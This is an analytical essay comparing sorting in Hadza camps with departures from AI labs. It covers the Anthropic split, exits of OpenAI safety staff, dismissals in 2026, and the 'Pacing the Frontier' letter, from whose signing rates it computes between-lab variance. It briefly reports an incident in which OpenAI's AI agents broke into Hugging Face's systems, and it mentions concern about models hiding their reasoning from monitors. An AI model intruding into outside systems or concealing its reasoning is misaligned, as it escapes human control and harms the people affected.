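A study of another foraging people, the Agta of the Philippines, provides some support for this view. *A friend in need is a friend indeed* (Daniel Smith, Dyble and colleagues, 2018) reports that, in an experiment, need was a better predictor of who received food than cooperative people's preference for one another.

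### Do people adapt to their camp?

The best predictor of a person's giving was how much their current campmates gave. For each extra straw that campmates gave on average, a person gave about half a straw more, and past giving added nothing to the prediction. Smith and colleagues take this as support for theories in which people learn local norms or cooperate when others do.

On its own, this result is weaker evidence for adaptation than it seems. If camps differ more than chance predicts, people will resemble their campmates whatever the reason, so the result largely restates the sorting. The case for adaptation is stronger when individual changes are also considered. The same people gave different amounts on different visits, yet on each visit the amounts were similar to their campmates'.

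Circumstances shared by a whole camp could produce the same pattern. A camp that had just hunted well might give more honey than a hungry one, even if nobody influenced anyone else. In 2013, some of the players also took part in a gambling game with honey, and willingness to gamble differed between camps too, with an F of 0.35. After Smith allowed for willingness to gamble, F for giving was 0.28, only just above 0.26, the value that chance would exceed one time in 20. Shared circumstances may therefore explain part of the pattern, although attitudes to risk do not explain all of it.

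People may also choose companions by moods or habits that last only weeks. The visits were one to three years apart, while Hadza camps move and change within weeks. Someone in a generous period might join others doing the same and behave quite differently by the next visit. To test this, researchers would have to follow camps as they form and break up.

Evidence from the Agta also suggests that the group itself matters. In *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation*, Smith, Dyble and colleagues (2016) found that patterns of cooperation varied greatly between camps. In camps whose membership changed less, people shared more with those who shared with them. This fits the idea that people cooperate differently when they expect to meet again, but camps may also be more stable because their members get on well.

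Adaptation fits the Hadza results better than the other explanation Apicella and colleagues proposed. The repeated games rule out strong, stable differences in generosity as the main reason camps differ, but they do not show how people come to behave like their campmates.

### What this means for selection between groups

In the honey game, each straw given away takes one unit from the giver and creates four for the camp, so C/B is 0.25. Under the basic condition C/B < F, giving could spread if F were above 0.25, as it was in three of the four years. If only honey mattered, Hadza camps would therefore differ by roughly the amount needed for a self-sacrificing trait to spread.

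But that condition also requires people to pass the trait on, and someone who is generous this year may not be generous next year. If generous camps raised more children, selection between camps would favour giving. That advantage would disappear if the children adopted the habits of whichever camps they later joined, a loss that appears in the third term of the Price equation. A camp's norm could still spread if the camp itself passed it on, but the study could not follow individual camps for long enough to show whether this happens.

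As in honeybees, groups can therefore come to differ strongly without any assortative fission, though here the reason is that each group may develop its own norm. If the staff of a new AI laboratory are more cautious than those of its parent, the founders may have been more cautious when they left, or become so at the new laboratory. Distinguishing the two requires evidence from before they left.

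The Hadza results may not apply fully to such employees. Laboratory studies in Western countries have found small to medium correlations between how cooperatively a person plays at different times, so the employees' dispositions may be more stable. Smith suggests that the longer gaps between the Hadza games, the changing but familiar companions, or cultural differences might explain the contrast. Other experiments found that people placed in a cooperative or uncooperative group carried its habits into later games. Employees who leave an AI lab together may likewise keep a shared attitude to risk that they learned there.

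## Who left the AI labs, and where they went

People who leave an AI lab can found a new one, join a rival, or move to an outside body such as a policy institute. Only founding a new lab is fission. Joining a rival is migration, and moving to an outside body takes someone out of the labs. A lab can also dismiss people, in which case managers rather than employees decide who goes.

All of these moves can sort people by safety commitment, but founding a new lab does so most strongly. In the invented laboratory of 150, F was 0.07 when six of the ten founders who left were committed to safety. If the same ten people instead join a rival that also has 150 staff, of whom 20% are committed, the rival's committed share rises only to 22.5%. The old laboratory's share still falls to 17%, but F is about 0.004 because the newcomers are a small minority at the rival. If all ten go to an outside body,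 the old laboratory's share falls by the same amount, and no other lab gains committed staff.

### The split that produced Anthropic

OpenAI (2020) announced on 29 December that its vice president of research, Dario Amodei, was leaving and that he and "a handful" of colleagues were planning a new project. They launched Anthropic about four weeks later, according to *Five things to know about Anthropic* in The New Indian Express.

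Accounts differ on how many founders Anthropic had. Contrary Research includes Benjamin Mann, who left OpenAI at about the same time, and the newsletter Projects of AI gives a total of eight. Anthropic's own statements point to seven. Dario Amodei gave that number about three and a half years after the founding, in remarks quoted by Gizmode. The prospectus for Anthropic's 2026 stock market listing describes a legal entity jointly owned by seven founders, according to the Israeli newspaper Globes. The seven are Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah.

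More people left than became founders. The Greek newspaper To Vima republished a *Wall Street Journal* account in which the Amodeis left with "nearly a dozen other employees", while Projects of AI puts the total at fourteen. An online discussion from the time, *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, lists Mann, Tom Henighan, Nicholas Joseph and Amanda Askell among those who left between December and February. All four joined Anthropic, which brings the total to at least eleven. People who followed within weeks of the founding are better treated as part of the same split, although by a strict definition anyone who joined after it was a migrant.

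OpenAI's announcement did not give a headcount, so the share of its staff who left is harder to determine. The company had 60 employees in 2017, according to the *Journal* account. Fourteen leavers would have been 23% of a staff of 60, or 9% of a staff of 150. The true share was probably nearer 9%, since OpenAI had grown by 2020.

The founders came from several parts of OpenAI, and at least four of the seven had held jobs connected with safety. Dario Amodei had run the safety team and a team that studied how models improve with scale. Daniela Amodei was vice president of safety and policy. McCandlish had joined as a safety researcher, and Olah led research into what happens inside AI models. Brown had led the training of GPT-3, the company's largest language model at the time. Kaplan had studied scaling, and Clark had worked on policy.

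Nobody went directly to Anthropic from the seven-person team that did most of OpenAI's work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The team's leader, Paul Christiano, left OpenAI around the same time but worked independently. Job titles are therefore a poor guide to who cared about safety. Some of the people most worried about it were engineers or policy staff.

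### The reasons for the split

OpenAI's announcement did not mention a dispute. It said the new project would probably focus "less on product development and more on research", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he looked forward to working with the founders. Companies usually describe senior departures politely, so the announcement is weak evidence that the two sides agreed about safety.

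Dario Amodei explained the split in an interview with Fortune (2023), saying that a group within OpenAI had believed more strongly than most of their colleagues that models would keep improving with more computing power, almost without limit. This belief gives people more reason to fear AI but also more reason to build larger models, so sorting by it could have made the new lab more cautious in some respects and faster in others. Daniela Amodei has put more emphasis on safety. She said that the founders wanted an organisation that put safety and responsibility first, according to Financial Express' *How seven OpenAI defectors built Anthropic into a trillion-dollar AI contender* (2026).

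The *Journal*'s account, based on interviews with current and former employees of both companies, describes a struggle over power and credit as well as safety. Dario Amodei felt that Altman underplayed his contributions. He and his sister kept Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's co-founders, off the language model project. In 2020 Altman accused the siblings of encouraging colleagues to complain about him to the board, which they denied. When Altman later asked Dario to stay, Dario said he would do so only if he reported directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman.

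These conditions were about authority, but they do not rule out a concern for safety, because someone who wants a company to be more careful needs the authority to make it so. In his final weeks at OpenAI, Dario Amodei wrote a memo contrasting companies that try to improve the world by selling products with companies that serve the public good by researching AI's dangers and opportunities. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

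The memo is better evidence of his motives than interviews from later years, when Anthropic had a commercial interest in presenting itself as the safer company. But it records one leader's views. The others who left might have shared them, or might have preferred working for him to working for Altman and Brockman.

### Safety or personal ties?

Anthropic's founders knew one another unusually well. Kaplan and Olah had shared a house with the Amodeis before any of them worked at OpenAI, and Dario had once tutored Olah in mathematics. According to Globes, Brown and McCandlish had been flatmates, and McCandlish had worked with Kaplan while studying for a doctorate at Stanford. Family, shared housing and university work connect six of the seven founders in a single chain. The seventh, Clark, had worked under the Amodeis at OpenAI, where Dario's circle was known as "the pandas", as had the other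 founders.

Many of these ties had formed among people who already worried about AI. Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, lived in the same group house as the siblings. He had founded a philanthropy that promoted effective altruism, a movement that took the dangers of AI seriously early on. Someone who left OpenAI only out of loyalty to this circle would still have joined a group strongly committed to safety. The baboon split in Kenya is hard to interpret for the same reason.

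The best check would again be to take people with the same ties, in this case those who had worked under the Amodeis, and compare those who left with those who stayed. This would require a record of what OpenAI's employees believed in 2020, which nobody seems to have made.

The available evidence suggests that concern about safety and loyalty to the Amodeis both played a part. Other people who were worried about safety left OpenAI at about the same time and went elsewhere, which loyalty does not explain, so safety may have influenced who left. Personal ties may have had more influence on which of the leavers joined Anthropic, since concern about safety does not explain why nobody on the main alignment team followed the Amodeis there.

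### Departures from OpenAI in 2024

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days after 95% of employees signed a letter demanding it. By May 2024, eight people known for their concerns about AI safety had recently left, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. At least four of them appear not to have signed the letter, so they already differed from most of their colleagues before they left.

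More senior people left during the rest of the year, and they went to several places.

| Person | Role at OpenAI | Left in 2024 | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder and chief scientist | May | Founded Safe Superintelligence |
| Jan Leike | Co-leader of the Superalignment team | May | Anthropic |
| John Schulman | Co-founder and alignment lead | August | Anthropic, then Thinking Machines |
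| Mira Murati | Chief technology officer | Autumn | Founded Thinking Machines |
| Miles Brundage | Senior adviser on readiness for advanced AI | October | Independent policy work |
| Lilian Weng | Safety lead | November | Thinking Machines |

Leike gave the clearest safety reason for leaving. He and Sutskever had led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI closed the team after they left. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total.

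Accounts of why Sutskever left OpenAI conflict. NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* attributes his departure to disagreements over how the company handled safety research, but Fortune (2024) reported at the time that his leaving statement seemed to suggest the opposite. In June he founded Safe Superintelligence, whose only declared goal and product is a safe superintelligence. This is good evidence of what he wanted to do next, but it does not settle why he left.

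Schulman said he left OpenAI for Anthropic to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, and not because OpenAI lacked support for alignment research. He left Anthropic after only five months to join Murati's start-up. Goldman (2025) found his reasons unclear, and Schulman said only that he had found the new opportunity extremely compelling. A count made in late 2024 would have included him as a safety researcher who had moved to the more cautious lab, but by February 2025 he no longer worked there.

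Thinking Machines says it aims to build AI that extends human will and judgement, and does not describe itself as a lab founded over safety. Yet the newsletter Obsolete reported in 2025 that it had hired both OpenAI's former safety lead and its former alignment lead. People who worked on safety at one lab may therefore gather at another that makes no special claim to safety.

Brundage chose to leave the labs altogether, so his departure removed a person concerned about safety from OpenAI without adding one to a rival. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reports that his reasons include OpenAI's growing limits on what he could publish. He also thought that people would take warnings about AI more seriously from someone outside the industry. OpenAI offered him funding, computing credits and early access to its models, but he had not decided whether to accept,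 because doing so might compromise his independence.

### How many safety staff had gone?

The best-known figure comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems able to do most economically valuable work. By August, he said, only about 16 remained, so about 14 (47%) had left.

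This estimate comes from Kokotajlo, a critic who had left four months earlier but still had friends working there. It roughly matches the names in the press. The Goldman and Transformer articles together name 16 people, including Kokotajlo. Some of them, such as the policy researcher Cullen O'Keefe, may not fit his definition of safety staff. The company told Goldman that it was proud of its safety record, but the article does not report a different count.

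Kokotajlo's estimate covers only the safety staff, so even if it is exactly right, it does not show how strongly the departures sorted people. Safety staff were nearly five times as likely to leave as other employees if 10% of the others left over the same period, but less than twice as likely if 25% did.

His count also combines several kinds of departure. OpenAI dismissed two people on Transformer's list, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Others joined Anthropic or founded a company. Kokotajlo described the departures as uncoordinated, with people "sort of individually giving up", and said he could not speak for everyone's reasons. Unlike in the Anthropic split, people left individually over several months and did not all join the same new lab.

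### Resignations in 2026

Anthropic has also lost staff who were worried about safety. Mrinank Sharma, who led its research on safeguards, resigned in February 2026. He warned that "the world is in peril" and wrote that it was hard to ensure that values truly governed actions. In the same week, Zoë Hitzig announced that she had left OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reports that she feared the company would use people's private conversations to influence their behaviour. Her ethical objection is serious but has little to do with catastrophic risk, so her resignation is weaker evidence of safety commitment as defined here.

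Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September drew much more attention. According to The State of AI, he had spent three years on pretraining, the initial training of models on large amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public concern in the following days.

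Coxon had already moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, which had the stronger reputation for safety, and he still considered it reckless. Counts of departing safety staff leave out people like him, who worked on making models more capable. People who stay at a lab may also agree with those who resign. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that key staff who were still at Anthropic publicly endorsed Coxon's view.

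What people give up when they leave is often more informative than what they say. Coxon left two months before his shares in the company were due to vest, and Kokotajlo gave up equity so that he could criticise OpenAI. Both made the kind of sacrifice that the definition of safety commitment requires. Founding a lab is harder to interpret, because it can be costly at first and very profitable later. Globes estimates that each of Anthropic's founders held shares worth $17 to $18 billion by the time of its stock market listing. They could not have known this in 2020, but someone could have joined them hoping to get rich.

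David Robinson, who had led work on transparency within OpenAI's safety team, also resigned in early October 2026. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Robinson then argued in *The Atlantic* that companies should run AI labs like nuclear plants.

In autumn 2026 Anthropic agreed to give staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to that of its own employees. Someone who left Anthropic for METR could therefore still examine Anthropic's systems, although the company told its employees not to share its models' designs with METR staff.

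### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the time Robinson resigned, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had argued that people should remain able to monitor advanced models. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives researchers a chance to notice dangerous behaviour. Balesni wanted AI companies to agree not to build models that hide this reasoning.

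Korbak had also been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR while METR investigated a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI said the researchers had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the company's 9 October statement, in which its research leaders denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. They said the investigation had found a breach beyond what the researchers had described publicly, but gave no further details, saying employment matters are generally private.

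According to a *Wall Street Journal* report, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a news site published a story in September about the design of OpenAI's latest model. Investigators suspected that the researchers had passed information about the company's model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. They asked to see the researchers' Signal messages to him and found that some of the three had set theirs to disappear. OpenAI said that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

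The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company and say OpenAI never explained in writing what they had mishandled. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that managers had objected to how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said he had permission to speak to Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from the proposal he shared. Greenblatt denies leaking any confidential information to the press.

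Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had no problem with the access itself, which leaves the reason for her dismissal unclear.

Korbak believes OpenAI fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its systems. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Balesni believes the company fired all three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

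Outsiders cannot tell who is right without the evidence that OpenAI has withheld. But whoever is right, the dismissals could sort people by their commitment to safety. If Korbak and Balesni are right, managers removed people because of that commitment. If OpenAI is right, it was enforcing a general rule about sensitive information, but people who work closely with outside safety organisations are the most likely to be dismissed under such a rule. The two dismissals of 2024 also fit either explanation, since both researchers had worked on the Superalignment team. To show that OpenAI treats safety staff more harshly, we would also need to know how many other employees it has dismissed for similar offences.

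### New labs founded for other reasons

Founding a new AI lab has become common, and most founders do not present it as a protest over safety. The press calls many of the new companies "neolabs", labs that put long-term research ahead of immediate profit. Singh (2026) reports in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that *The Economist* counted 29 founded over two years. Together they had raised $23 billion, and fewer than 35% had released a commercial product.

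The investment firm Leonis Capital gives a much higher figure of 119 neolabs, which have received $94.3 billion since 2024. Its report, which appears in Chinese in 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), includes companies working on robotics and scientific research as well as those building general models. Both counts average about $0.8 billion per lab, so the longer list does not just add tiny start-ups.

Neither figure is a count of fissions, because some neolabs did not begin inside another lab. Ben Spector, for example, took leave from a doctorate at Stanford to run Flapping Airplanes, which is developing new ways to train AI models.

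Discovery Loop is a clearer case of fission. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 after 27 years to found it, with backing from Google's parent company, Alphabet, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Chief Scientist Jeff Dean Quits After 27 Years* (2026). Other former senior Google employees joined him as founders. By December the company had 43 staff and had raised $1.2 billion to speed up scientific research with AI, according to *Startups*, from the news digest AIAIAI.FYI. Since Alphabet backed the company, the founders probably didn't leave Google over a bitter disagreement.

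Leonis Capital compares neolab funding to an auction for researchers who leave large companies. Investors often judge a neolab by who founded it and who has agreed to join, since it may have no product or revenue. A well-known researcher can therefore start a lab without first falling out with an employer. Such splits probably sort people more by reputation and willingness to take risks than by commitment to safety.

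Safety is rare among the stated aims of the best-known new labs. Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors* describes five of them. Flapping Airplanes is pursuing new training methods, Humans& wants to help people collaborate, Reflection AI is building an open model, and Periodic Labs aims to automate scientific research. Only the fifth, Safe Superintelligence, names safety as its purpose. Thinking Machines and Discovery Loop don't, which makes the total one lab in seven.

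These seven are famous and well funded, so they may not represent the rest. If Safe Superintelligence were the only one of *The Economist*'s 29 to cite safety, the share would be 3%. Singh describes safety as an emerging theme among the new labs but does not say how many have adopted it. The true share could be higher than the 14% among these seven, but it would have to be several times higher for most new labs to cite safety. Anthropic's founding is therefore a poor guide to how a typical new lab begins.

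## Measuring how far labs differ in safety commitment

People who resign over safety reveal something about their own commitment to it, but a lab's average commitment also depends on the thousands who stay. To calculate F for AI labs, we need to know how safety commitment varies among all their staff.

Differences in safety commitment between labs are hard to measure because commitment is about what people would give up for safety, and most employees never face that choice. Asking them directly helps little, since nearly everyone at an AI lab can say they care about safety, and employees who think a manager might see their answers have a reason to say what their managers want to hear.

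To measure safety commitment well, we would need to ask staff at several labs the same question at about the same time, and give everyone the same chance of hearing it. We would also need each lab's headcount, because 300 positive answers mean more in a company of 1,000 than in one of 10,000. And a positive answer should require giving something up, or people willing to give up very little will answer the same way as people willing to give up a lot.

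Careless answers add to the variation within each lab and make F too low. If a whole lab's staff feel pressure to answer in one way, the lab's average shifts, which can make F too high or too low. Collecting more answers would not correct this shift.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The nearest thing to such a measure is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that employees of several AI companies published on 28 July. The letter warns that AI development could speed up beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace automated AI development.

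The letter's website gives a running total but doesn't break it down by lab. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on the day of publication, when it had 1,134 signatories. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google, 62 at Meta and 18 elsewhere. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports the same total. More people signed later, and the software developer Simon Willison gives a total of 1,324.

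Headcounts for the same day come from Andrew Trask, who took them from LinkedIn. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reproduces his figures. Combined with the saved list, they give these signing rates:

| Lab | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn | Signing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 5,567 | 9.6% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 10,473 | 3.2% |
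| Google | 191 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| All three | 1,054 | 26,259 | 4.0% |

Anthropic's staff were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's and five times as likely as Google's. Trask counted signatories himself that evening by searching the website for each company's name. His counts were slightly higher, but the rates were almost the same, at 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google.

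The headcounts are less certain than the signature counts. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that Anthropic had 5,300 staff on 30 September, according to its prospectus. The company was growing fast, so LinkedIn's larger figure for July is probably an overestimate. If Anthropic had 5,000 employees at the time, its signing rate was 10.7%.

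Google's rate may be too high because the headcount seems to cover only its AI division, Google DeepMind, while the signatories come from the whole company and include at least one person from its cloud business. If a third of them worked outside DeepMind, the division's true rate was 1.2%.

There is no suitable headcount for Meta. The French article *Anthropic déclare des dépenses de personnel de 1,7 milliard de dollars* says Meta has 67,000 employees, which would make its signing rate 0.09%, but that headcount covers the whole company, including its social networks.

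### Calculating F

Across the three labs in the table, 4.0% of staff signed. Anthropic's rate is 5.6 percentage points above this average, OpenAI's is 0.9 below it and Google's is 2.1 below it. Squaring these distances and weighting them by each lab's share of the staff gives a between-group variance of 0.00086. The total variance is 0.040 × 0.960, or 0.0385, so:

F = 0.00086/0.0385 = 0.022

About 2% of the variation in signing therefore lies between labs, and the rest within them. For Anthropic and OpenAI alone, F is 0.018. Weighting all three labs equally raises the three-lab F only to 0.025, because the labs don't differ much in size. If Anthropic had 5,000 staff and the other headcounts were right, F would be 0.027. Including all of Meta's employees would more than double F, to 0.047, mainly because it would add tens of thousands of people who have little to do with AI.

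Chance does not explain the difference. If signatures had been distributed at random among the 26,259 employees, the expected F would have been 2/26,258, or 0.00008. The observed value is nearly 300 times higher. People probably signed in clusters, since colleagues persuade one another, but even if employees had acted in blocks of ten who all signed or all refused, the expected F would still have been below 0.001.

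F is low partly because few people signed. Even if all 1,054 signatories had worked at Anthropic, F would have been only 0.16, since more than four-fifths of Anthropic's staff would still have been non-signatories, like everyone at the other two labs. Signing is also a yes-or-no measure of a trait that varies by degree, so someone who nearly signed counts the same as someone who thought the letter was absurd.

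We can estimate F for the underlying trait if we assume that commitment follows a bell curve with the same spread at every lab, and that everyone above a common threshold signed. Based on the signing rates, Anthropic's average would then be 0.55 standard deviations above OpenAI's and 0.78 above Google's. The average Anthropic employee would be more committed than about 71% of OpenAI's staff. F would be 0.08 for the three labs, and 0.06 for Anthropic and OpenAI alone.

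These estimates are extrapolated from the most committed few per cent of staff to everyone else. They are too high if Anthropic has an unusually large group of very committed people but its other staff are much like OpenAI's. A value of 0.08 would be close to the 0.07 for the invented laboratory when six of its ten founders were committed, and far below the 0.24 to 0.39 for giving in Hadza camps.

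### Counting only technical staff

A lab's researchers and engineers may influence how it builds AI more than its sales staff do, so F is worth calculating separately for them. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that technical employees made up 56% of Anthropic's workforce, down from 61% a year earlier. Based on LinkedIn's headcount, 56% is about 3,100 people. This count includes more than research staff, but it is the closest available, and there seems to be no equivalent for OpenAI or Google.

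If technical staff make up 56% of the workforce at all three labs and every signatory is technical, the signing rates among technical staff are 17.1% at Anthropic, 5.6% at OpenAI and 3.3% at Google, and F rises to 0.041. If the technical share at OpenAI and Google is instead 40%, F is 0.030, and if it is 80%, F is 0.052.

Much of this increase is arithmetic, because the same signatures are now divided among fewer people. With the bell-curve method and 56% at every lab, F rises only from 0.08 to 0.10. Even 0.10 is probably too high, since the list includes recruiters, salespeople and at least one lawyer. The list doesn't allow a more exact calculation, because many people give no job title and many others give "Member of Technical Staff", which can describe almost any technical role.

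Seniority also affected who signed. As thezvi notes, far more than 4% of the best-known people at these companies signed. F could therefore be quite different among the main decision-makers, but calculating it for them would require a list of each lab's senior staff, including those who did not sign.

### What a signature cost

The letter did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, spoke to many signatories and said "they don't want a pause", only the option of one (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Some signatories went further in their comments on the website, and one raised the possibility of an indefinite ban on AI development. The signatories therefore probably range from people who would accept large sacrifices to people who want a sensible precaution.

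A person could strongly support an enforced slowdown without being committed to safety. Someone in a Prisoner's Dilemma can refuse to cooperate unilaterally and still want a rule that makes everybody cooperate, since the rule would set their own side back no more than its rivals. Anthropic takes a similar position at company level in its prospectus. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too.

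Signing may even have benefited some employees financially. The Next Web reports the suspicion that leading companies support safety rules because the rules would hold back new competitors. Most employees of these companies own shares in them, so they could gain from this. There is no direct evidence that this motivated anyone to sign.

How difficult it was for employees to sign the letter also depended on their employer. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the letter's wording. Anthropic's chief executive and several of its co-founders signed. Gold's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely, and that Meta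 declined to comment. Meta's chief scientist signed, but on the same day its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, criticised rival labs for talking so much about "doom".

Employees of Google and Meta therefore had more reason to worry about how their managers would react, so Anthropic and OpenAI are the fairest pair to compare. Even then, the signature of Anthropic's chief executive may have encouraged more people there to sign, because they trusted his judgement or wanted to please him.

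Anonymous signatures give some indication of how risky people thought signing was. Of the 267 people who withheld their names, 128 worked at Anthropic, 67 at Google and 58 at OpenAI. They made up 35% of Google's signatories, 24% of Anthropic's and 18% of OpenAI's, which fits the idea that signing felt riskier at Google. Excluding anonymous signatures lowers the signing rates to 7.3% at Anthropic, 2.6% at OpenAI and 1.2% at Google, and lowers F to 0.018. The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI therefore doesn't depend on anonymous signatures.

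Some evidence suggests that signing did reflect real concern. Jacob Coxon, who gave up shares when he resigned from Anthropic, had signed under his own name. So had David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI, and the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed. But these are only five cases, and people who work on safety are more likely both to sign such a letter and to come into conflict with their employer over safety, so the pattern is weak evidence about the other signatories.

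### Who heard about the letter

A signing rate depends on how many people had the chance to sign as well as how many were willing. If everyone at Anthropic heard about the letter but only a third of OpenAI's staff did, equal willingness at both labs would produce almost exactly the observed rates of 9.6% and 3.2%.

The most serious weakness in the comparison is that there seems to be no public record of how many people at each lab received the petition before it was published. Employees passed it around inside their companies first, as Metz and Ghaffary note in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the effort, according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. A company of 5,567 people is easier to canvass than one nearly twice its size, and organisers would naturally start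 with people they already knew were concerned.

Publicity after 28 July reduced this problem, since employees who followed the news would have heard about the letter. The list then grew by about 17%, from 1,134 names to 1,324. Most willing people may have already signed, or those who missed the first round may have seen little point in adding their names. The later total isn't broken down by lab, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI caught up.

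Timing may also have affected the labs differently. OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Its employees may have been more alarmed than usual, or less willing to sign something that looked like criticism of their colleagues.

### Other possible measures

*We Will Not Be Divided*, an open letter from early 2026, also came from employees of more than one lab, but it concerned military uses of AI. A person can oppose those uses without worrying much about AI causing a catastrophe, or the reverse. The signatories worked at Google and OpenAI, so the letter cannot be used to compare either lab with Anthropic.

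A confidential survey would avoid many of the problems with public letters, but no published survey seems to have asked staff at several labs the same questions about safety. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers about how AI was changing their work. A similar survey could include questions about what people would sacrifice for safety, but it would need to cover other labs to help calculate F.

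Charitable pledges come closer to measuring real sacrifice. According to thezvi, Anthropic gives employees special voting shares almost entirely in proportion to how much of their stock they have pledged to charity. Pledging is costly, and the company can measure it exactly. But pledges reflect generosity in general, and the data cover only one lab.

TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports May 2025 estimates of staff retention and movement between labs from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks the careers of technology workers. Of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023, 80% were still there two years later, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and nearly 11 times as likely to leave Google DeepMind for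 Anthropic as the reverse.

These moves would be consistent with engineers steadily sorting themselves by safety commitment. Heather Doshay, a partner at SignalFire, thinks Anthropic's mission attracts applicants. But Mint's *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war* points out that Anthropic's models were also very popular with software developers, the people it was trying to hire. SignalFire attributes part of the flow to Anthropic's being "the hot new startup". If the ratios compare numbers of people rather than rates, they also depend on company size. If one company has three times as many engineers as another, and engineers at both are equally likely to switch, three people will leave the larger company for every one who leaves the smaller.

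Retention is even harder to interpret. Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept almost the same share of their staff, although their signing rates differ by a factor of five. Money is a simpler reason to stay. Tiền Phong's *Mỹ*, relaying a CNN report, cites an estimate that 96% of Anthropic's employees owned shares worth more than $1 million when the company listed on the stock market. Andrew Benson, whose company produced the estimate, said staff knew what they would lose by leaving. A strong commitment to safety can also make people leave, as it did Coxon, so high retention isn't clearly a sign of commitment.

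The letter is therefore the best of these measures, despite its faults. It suggests that Anthropic's staff were more concerned about the pace of AI than OpenAI's, but uneven canvassing could explain much or all of the gap.

### Where the difference came from

Even an exact measurement of the labs in 2026 would not show that the 2020 split caused the difference between them. At most about fourteen people left OpenAI in that split. If all of them had stayed at Anthropic and signed, they would account for less than 3% of its 533 signatures, and Anthropic's signing rate without them would still have been 9.3%.

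Almost all the signatories joined after the founders. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so at least 82% of its staff in September 2026 had arrived in the previous 21 months. If the founders caused today's difference, they must have done so indirectly, through the people they hired and how they ran the company.

The founding group seems to have been unusually willing to sign. Of the eleven people known by name to have left OpenAI for Anthropic around the time of the split, at least seven signed. But this is weak evidence about their views in 2020, because they were senior by 2026 and senior people signed more often.

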